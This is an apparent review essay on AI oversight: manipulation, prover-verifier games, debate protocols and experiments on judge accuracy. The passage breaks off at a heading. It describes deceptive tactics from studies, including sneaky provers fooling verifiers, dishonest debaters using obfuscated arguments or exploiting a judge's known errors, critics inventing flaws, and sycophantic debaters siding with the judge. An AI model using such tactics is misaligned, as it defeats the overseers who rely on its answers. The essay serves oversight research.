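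By Noggle's standard, telling the story is acceptable if the speaker aims to make the person about as worried as the heater warrants, and manipulative if the speaker aims to cause panic. This standard seems sensible, but applying it requires knowing how dangerous the heater is, so it is hard to use on the questions where evaluators most need help.

That account also depends on the influencer's aim, but best-of-n sampling can select a frightening story without anything trying to frighten anyone. Michael Klenk's account, also in the encyclopedia, fits that case better. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. A developer who rewards approval and never checks how the model got it is arguably negligent in this sense.

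*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally influencing people's decisions in a hidden way by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Persuasion instead offers reasons that people can evaluate. The owner of the heater knows they are reading a story, but probably not that the system picked it from hundreds for its emotional effect. If the system disclosed this, the influence would no longer be hidden, and the story would probably not count as manipulation under this definition.

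This test is practical because people can apply it without knowing the true risk. The encyclopedia objects that some manipulation is perfectly open, such as nagging and guilt trips. Susser and colleagues reply that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. Experiments would have to test whether people discount a frightening story after learning why they are reading it, and a standard disclosure that everyone skips would hardly help.

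Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that possible definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A model trained to change minds has an incentive to tell the heater story, and the selection is covert, but the story does no harm and the model may have no intent. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people when their designers never meant them to.

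In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Scott Alexander distinguishes methods of persuasion by whether they favor the truth. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, done right, it can only prove true things. Stories and rhetoric are symmetric, meaning they work equally well for either side. A health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos and who survived thanks to research the company funded. Alexander expects good film-makers to make both equally convincing. He doesn't reject symmetric methods entirely, since the other side will use them, but he thinks people who rely on them win only by coincidence.

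The heater story fails Alexander's test because a system searching for a tragic story would find one whether the heater's risk was high or low. Suppose ten million homes have this heater. If it kills one household in 1,000, there are 10,000 tragic stories to choose from, and if it kills one in a million, there are still ten. By Bayes' rule, finding a story multiplies the odds of the higher risk over the lower one by about one, so it shouldn't change anybody's estimate of the risk. If the system had picked a single household at random and that family had died, the same story would multiply those odds by 1,000.

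Researchers can also test whether a method is symmetric by having one system argue for both true and false claims, as in the experiments where GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. This test makes Alexander's distinction the most useful of these for training, though a strict ban on symmetric methods would go too far. According to the encyclopedia, graphic warnings about smoking don't seem obviously manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new. A vivid case can make someone take seriously a statistic they had ignored, and the Monty Hall letters show that a valid proof may not be enough to convince people.

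Asymmetry also depends on the audience. Alexander says logical debate works only on people who take part in good faith and are smart enough to understand the issues. A bad proof is as convincing as a good one to an evaluator who can't find the error in it.

### Training a model to show its work

One response is to train models to write arguments whose errors are easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, so rewarding only correctness had made correct answers harder for people to recognize.

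The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

- The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using an answer key and solutions from earlier provers.
- The prover learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned the most for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier found convincing.

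The ideal result has two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. With both, acceptance would prove that even the most surprising answer is correct. A weaker guarantee would be enough for the claim that starts at 2%. If the verifier accepts every correct solution and one in 147 incorrect solutions, its acceptance raises the credence to 75%.

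Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds. By the end, people found its solutions as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and many more of them were correct. This is encouraging because the prover had trained against a small AI system, not people.

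But the sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and people got worse at spotting them, though Kirchner and colleagues caution that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Learning to convince the verifier therefore seems to have made both correct and incorrect solutions more convincing to people. The method favours the truth because developers can use the answer key to train the verifier on the sneaky prover's tricks and to reward the helpful prover for correct solutions.

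They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is approval-based training. They let each round run until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct, then retrained the verifier on the new mistakes. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, so retraining helped. However, another flawed pilot study found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

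The size of the verifier mattered too. Training became unstable when the verifier's initial training had used only a ten-thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check some solutions. That would limit the method's use on systems far more capable than the people who check them.

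Readability also reduced accuracy, an effect the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. If that gap held for other tasks, developers would have a commercial reason to prefer the unreadable model.

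Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another write the justification. Kim and Lee built such a system with small open models. They trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover they trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game. Some of that gap may exist because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

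They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge, though the translations became shorter and more structured. A translator's justification doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable if the evaluator only needs to check whether the answer is right, as in mathematics, but not if they want to know why the system recommended something.

Both teams relied on maths problems with known answers. For questions without known answers, developers would have to hope that a model that learned to write checkable solutions in maths would also write them in other subjects. Neither experiment tested whether this happens.

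## How is an opponent supposed to expose a misleading answer?

Debate is a way of training AI systems on questions that have no answer key. A second system looks for errors in the first one's answer and earns a reward for convincing the judge that it has found one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game:

- Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. Both may give the same answer.
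- They take turns making short statements.
- A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, who should be the one that said the most useful true thing.
- The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong. The debate ends when neither side thinks it can change the judge's mind again. The judge reads only the line of argument that the debaters thought would decide the matter, not a full list of the merits of Bali and Alaska.

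The debates take place only during training. Afterwards the system can simply state its answer.

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting. If the claim is right, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because any lie gives its opponent a way to win. Having the debaters commit to their answers at the start seems to help. In a toy version with images of handwritten digits, the honest side won 89% of games when the liar had to commit to one false digit and 74% when it could keep changing its answer.

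They also admit that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. But opposed rewards give each debater a reason to expose the other. If both were rewarded when both seemed honest, they could agree on the same lie.

### When a critic changes what the model learns

A debate with one answer and one reply shows how this is meant to work. The model proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The model earns a reward for acceptance and the critic earns one for rejection. The numbers in this example are made up:

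| What the judge hears | Chance of accepting the true answer | Chance of accepting the false answer | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.60 | 0.75 | False |
| The strongest honest critique of each answer | 0.55 | 0.30 | True |
| The same, but the critic can also invent a flaw in the true answer | 0.25 | 0.30 | False |

For any answer, let A be the chance that the judge accepts it unopposed, and let D be the most that any critique can lower that chance. A good critic leaves each answer with A − D, so the model learns the true answer if:

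A(true) − D(true) > A(false) − D(false)

Rearranging gives:

D(false) − D(true) > A(false) − A(true)

The right-hand side is the false answer's head start, which is 0.15 here. The true answer wins only if criticism hurts the false answer more than the true one by a margin larger than this. With honest critiques, the difference is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, so the true answer wins. With the invented flaw, it is only 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, so the false answer wins again. Critics must therefore be able to refute false answers, and it must also be hard for them to make a true answer look bad.

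For the true answer to win, critics must lower the score of every false answer the model might find below the true answer's. Suppose the true answer scores 0.55, and critics can push 99 false answers below that but can only lower the hundredth to 0.58. The hundredth then scores highest, and a model under enough optimization pressure will probably find it.

The critic doesn't have to find the flaw in the false answer every time, though. Suppose the judge accepts that answer at the original rate of 0.75 whenever the critic misses the flaw. If the critic never invents flaws, the true answer still wins as long as the critic finds the real flaw more than 44% of the time.

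A critic can also make the judge more accurate without fixing the training. In this example, the model learns the false answer with or without a critic that can invent flaws, even though adding the critic raises the judge's accuracy from 42.5% to 47.5% when half the answers are true.

### Critics that nobody answers

OpenAI has built critics of this one-sided kind, which list problems in an answer for a human evaluator, with no one defending the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. Other people then looked for flaws in new summaries, and those who could see eight suggestions from the model found about 50% more flaws than those who couldn't.

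Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, with a planted flaw that was hard to spot. People found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers of these summaries also checked the other criticisms, and judged 71% valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't. The model's help raised the number of valid criticisms per summary from 0.62 to 0.96 and the number of invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

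This critic had learned by imitation, so it had no incentive to invent flaws, but it may have left real ones unmentioned. Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggest that their models could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed without putting the flaw into words, and this gap was not clearly smaller in larger models. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize those summaries improved faster. The researchers didn't know whether this would still hold if models learned both skills through reinforcement learning.

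In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, on people's ratings of its comments about computer code. This training also rewards approval, and raters could easily approve of a plausible comment about a bug that doesn't exist. To reduce this risk, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into most of the code, so that raters knew of at least one real error a good critique should mention.

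CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

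But CriticGPT also invented bugs. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". Shorter critiques contained fewer invented bugs but also missed more real ones. When human reviewers worked with CriticGPT, they often deleted its comments, and the teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone while catching about as many real ones.

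The critics failed on a harder test. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times, until they had wrong programs that people struggled to tell from right ones. Showing people one critique of each program didn't significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had used far more computing power to find the programs than to criticize them. If so, developers who optimize answers harder will also have to put more effort into criticism.

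### Following one disputed branch

A longer debate lets the first system reply when the critic invents a flaw. If the best reply raises the true answer's score from 0.25 back to 0.50, while the best defence of the false answer raises its score only from 0.30 to 0.35, the true answer wins. The critic can then attack that reply, and so on. Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to work out how much such exchanges could achieve.

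Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI system can show it a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can settle those in NP. Each extra round of argument and reply widens the range of problems it can settle. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

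One example is counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. She then has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. She says 43,391 for the lower half, where the true number is 43,390. Her opponent, Bob, disputes that half, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about one number. If that number is 91, which Alice has counted as prime, the judge can see that it equals 7 × 13, so Alice loses. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test one number, instead of testing a million. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have won, because every range he disputed would have led to a number she was right about.

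The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the judge always gets the final check right. A systematic mistake about one number in a million is enough for Alice to defend a false count, if she knows about it. For example, if the judge thinks 91 is prime, which is an easy mistake to make, she can steer the debate to 91. Bob can't avoid it, because 91 is the only place where her count is wrong.

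Irving and colleagues argue that once judges pass some threshold of ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit what debate can achieve, but they say only experiments can show whether people pass it. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they may lose track of a long debate even if each step is simple. The researchers suggest remedies such as better instructions, training for judges and majority votes, though majority votes would do little about mistakes that most people share.

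The analogy also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Bob could refute Alice's count only because he knew how many primes each range contains.

### An error that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described what can happen when debaters don't know where an error is. The researchers had organized debates about physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. For instance, some debaters made ambiguous claims and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy, designed with AI debaters in mind, was to save a copy of the debater when it made a claim and let the opponent question that copy, which wouldn't have access to later parts of the debate.

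They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion with errors in only a few steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps contain the errors.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some number and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But a debater who could always tell which one, as the debate kept dividing the range, could factor the number.

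Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that finding factors is extremely hard, so failing to find one proves little. The judge had no such clue in their physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. To build one, the debater repeatedly chooses subclaims that sound like something an honest debater would say, each probably true if the conclusion is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong.

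Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the error only 2% of the time, so the argument looks almost the same as an honest one of that length, which always passes. In both cases, the opponent says that there is an error somewhere but that they can't locate it. If the judge trusts such arguments, dishonest debaters will use them, and if the judge distrusts them, honest debaters who use them will lose. Criticism therefore lowers the judge's ratings of the true and false answers by about the same amount, and the answer that was rated higher beforehand wins.

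Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can't achieve the PSPACE result. They thought a judge could trust only arguments short enough for the debaters to find a single error, or robust enough that the conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions can't be justified with either kind of argument. An expert may rightly feel 90% sure of something because of long experience, but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

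### Estimating errors instead of finding them

Writing out the whole argument for people to check would remove the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the readable version can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own computation is short. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the method of following one branch, but the critic only has to estimate how likely each step is to be wrong, which is easier than finding the error.

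Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice answers a question, Bob says how likely each possible answer is, and Alice receives a small payment that is larger, on average, the more likely he thinks hers is. Each round then goes as follows:

- Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, or declines to bet. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
- Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. These imply a probability for the claim itself. If it differs from his earlier one, Alice wins or loses the difference.
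- Alice chooses a subclaim, and the next round is about that one, with higher stakes.

In the last round, human judgment settles the bet. The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice wins.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to pick one to attack and would find the false one only 10% of the time. Here he can say that the answer is certainly false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent if one of the ten is false.

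Suppose the judge can check any subclaim directly. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Betting the other way also averages zero, so she can't make money from an error she can't locate. But if all ten subclaims were true and she knew it, she would win 0.1 every time by betting that 90% is too low, so Bob can't safely give low probabilities to everything.

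Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average winnings from false answers low. They describe the computing power he needs as comparable to hers, but it depends on how many subclaims she uses at each step. Their upper bound on it includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, although a real estimator might need much less computing power than the bound.

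The proof also only shows that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs his strategy with an algorithm that uses the true answers, so nobody could run it on a question whose answer is unknown. In practice, Bob would have to learn to estimate well through training.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The rules also have to protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose her answer is true and depends on all ten subclaims, which she knows are true. Bob says that the answer is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely, as before. His probabilities are consistent, so he receives no penalty in that round. He was completely wrong about the answer but wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim, and Alice can bet on only one of them. If she has to split that subclaim into ten more, he can shrink his error again.

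Raising the stakes each round makes up for this if they grow at least as fast as Bob can shrink his errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that Alice's argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. The stakes then grow by a factor of ρ each round.

They give the example of whether most studies show that a drug works. If 40 out of 60 do, at least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 40/10, or 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument that needs all 40 of its steps to be right has a ρ of 40. With the same 1% chance of error per step, its chance of failing could be as high as 40%.

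Training takes more debates when ρ, the factor by which the stakes grow each round, is large. If the stakes grow tenfold in each of six rounds, the reward for a correct answer is about a millionth of the final stake, and developers would need to run about a million debates before the training signal became clear. With a ρ of 3, they would need roughly 700.

If the best argument Alice can find is unstable, she may lose even though she is right and knows it. The guarantee against false answers doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol fails by rejecting some truths rather than by accepting falsehoods. That is the safer way to fail, but it makes debate less useful for surprising truths that rest on a long chain of reasoning. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean,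 a language for proofs that computers can check, and save the debate for claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They say it is an open problem how many practical questions have stable arguments.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given the others), which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the July 2026 version's six authors found the mistake and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

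Even with a stable argument, an honest Alice has to know whether each subclaim she relies on is true. The judge also has to decide the last round correctly, so a judge who thinks 91 is prime would still cause problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say future protocols should address systematic human error and debaters who hide information in their subclaims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters can reveal things they shouldn't while staying honest and following the rules.

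## Does hearing a debate help the judge find the truth?

The case for debate depends on judges usually reaching the right verdict after hearing both sides. To test whether they do, researchers stage debates about questions whose answers they know and count how often the verdict is correct. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed.

Consultancy can be a weak baseline for debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the experiments where debate beat it assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would then be right 50% of the time, however much the consultants knew. In *open* consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so a trusting judge is as accurate as the consultant. Beating ordinary consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate is better than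 asking a knowledgeable system and believing it.

### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues also used. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer the questions. Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters were people who could read the passage, which the judge couldn't. The debates had no fixed length and lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and judges could ask questions. Judges were more accurate in these debates than in consultancies, where many of their mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

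Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges find the correct answer. Optimizing the debaters to be persuasive made the judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates, and AI judges were more accurate when judging these models. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent did not improve the judges' accuracy.

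These are the most encouraging results for debate because they seem to reverse the original worry. When both sides were more skilled, the extra skill seems to have helped the side with the evidence more than the side without it. If optimizing for persuasion always favoured falsehood, more persuasive debaters should have made judges less accurate, which did not happen.

The contrast with consultancy may depend on the choice of baseline, though. In the New York University team's preliminary experiments, described in *NYU Debate Training Update*, judge accuracy also rose with debater skill in baselines that lacked debate's distinctive features. The published paper used new consultancy baselines.

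Hiding the text from the judge also favours debate. Both debaters know all the facts, and a single quotation can settle many questions. The judge starts knowing almost nothing, so anything true that a debater reveals is likely to help. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than weighing it better. People overseeing a very capable AI system may have all the relevant documents but be unable to follow its reasoning, a problem that quotations cannot solve.

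### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including maths, coding and logic, with AI judges weaker than the debaters. On tasks where the researchers didn't hide a text from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone, and its lead over consultancy was smaller.

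*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate helps such a judge. A proposer wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, which was the same model, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the two then argued their positions. A weaker model from the same family saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. An update in June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added maths problems.

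The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect answers. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and proposer's defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
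|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
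| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases. Debate did less well when compared with showing judges only the answer. On maths, the proposer's defence made judges worse, and part of debate's advantage over consultancy came from repairing that damage. The gpt-oss judge did no better after a maths debate than after reading only the answer, although this is one of the five cases where debate beat consultancy. Debate was clearly better than both alternatives on the logic puzzles, and on code for the larger Qwen pair.

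For that Qwen pair, the published accuracy figures imply that the judge accepted wrong programs about 28 percentage points less often under debate than under consultancy, and accepted correct ones about as often. We would expect this result if debate helps the judge tell correct programs from wrong ones.

One critique from an independent critic gave the judge the whole benefit, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable. This is a little disappointing because, in the complexity-theory analogy, extra rounds let a weak judge settle harder questions, although one good objection may be all these problems need. On code, a second independent consultant didn't improve the judge's performance enough to close the gap, so the benefit came from having a critic and not just from using more computing power.

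A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections to the update. The first was that macro-F1 can favour debate unfairly, because a judge who guesses scores better if its guesses are balanced between yes and no. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which still showed the five gains, of between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points. The second was that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an opponent, which makes the setup more like an elaborate grader. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version of debate isn't adversarial.

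### Checking the critic or believing it

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge verifies the critique instead of summarizing it as testimony.

In the two code pairings where debate failed, neither condition held. The critics were no better than the judges, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 78% of the reviewed cases, with or without a critic. But the first paper had only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so we can't conclude from it that both matter.

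The update casts some doubt on the second condition. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 (roughly, it got 87.5% of the verdicts right) on problems where the critic was right, but 0.466 where the critic was wrong, even though it nearly always appeared to do its own checking. Critics probably make most of their mistakes on the hardest problems, which would explain some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the time the judges were probably accepting the critic's view without really checking it. They also suspect that judges and critics from the same family share blind spots.

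If the judge mostly follows the critic, debate works only as long as the critic is trying to be right. Nobody trained these critics to win, and they mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, not by inventing flaws. If a critic were prone to inventing flaws, as CriticGPT was, a judge that followed it would start rejecting correct answers.

A more capable judge might rely on the critic less. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues ran debates about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Judges with greater general capability performed better, but more capable debaters did not.

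### People who start out wrong

Human judges bring their own opinions to a debate. Recchia and colleagues found that people often became surer of an AI's wrong answer after researching it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether an opponent can correct mistaken beliefs, using disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have strong views.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied debates about technologies most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing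 supersonic market or only funded exploratory research.

Carro and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant increase. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. They conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so people would have improved even by forgetting their first answer and guessing. Judges gave 53 correct verdicts out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. If both methods worked equally well, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The experiment suggests that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy. A judge who is right 58% of the time would also be a poor source of rewards.

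Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with each other before their final verdict added nothing. People were at least 85% confident in about a quarter of their verdicts, and 75% of those verdicts were right. Developers could therefore reward a model only when the judge is sure, but they would have to discard most of the debates.

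AI judges gained less from hearing the same debates:

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so hearing a debate could improve their accuracy only slightly and might mislead them. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't already answer. Gemma's sharp drop in accuracy is more worrying, because developers would want to use a small model to judge a much stronger one to make automated training cheap.

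Panels of AI judges were least accurate when they had to agree. In panels of three, where each judge was told to hold a true or false belief about the topic, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges mostly gave in to the majority, whichever side it took. A developer using several AI judges would do better to count their votes separately.

### A few facts to check

A small experiment in 2026 found that a judge was easier to fool when it could verify some of the debaters' claims. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model argued about fictional countries after reading a page-long description that the judge couldn't see. The judge could ask another copy that had the description a few yes-or-no questions.

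When the judge was the same 70-billion-parameter model and could not ask questions, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of 318 debates. It won 8.8% when the judge could ask one question, 9.4% with two, and 5.3% with five. The dishonest debater won more often against an 8-billion-parameter judge, with 18.6% when the judge could ask no questions and 26.1% when it could ask two.

The judges went wrong in two ways. Sometimes they asked about a true statement in words that the description didn't quite support. In one case, the description recorded that a government had paid a penalty, but not whether anyone disputed it. The judge asked whether the text stated that the government had paid "without dispute", got the answer "no", and held this against the honest debater. At other times, judges confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted the rest of that debater's argument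 more.

Better-worded answers would probably fix the first problem. The second is more serious for debate, because a debater who knows which claims the judge will check can make sure those are true. With 20 questions the larger judge made no mistakes, though in only 39 debates. So the danger seems to be that a judge checks a few claims and concludes too much from them.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

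In most of these experiments, the "liar" is a debater assigned the wrong answer, and it may not know that the answer is wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models argue better for what they believe. The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions to four models, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave stable answers. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

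All four models won more often when arguing for their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those *against* the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt that this applies to AI systems.

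A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge already agreed. Language models learn from similar text and may end up with similar moral opinions. When a question was debated repeatedly, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, so the arguments apparently mattered less than the question. Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether belief helped the judge find the truth.

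It did reveal a bias that could affect other debates. When one debater could read the other's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six model pairings. Later experiments, including the one with 507 people, had both debaters write at the same time.

When the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to argue the judge's side. If debaters in training can choose their answers, the reward for winning could teach them this sycophancy too.

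### Debaters that nobody trained to win

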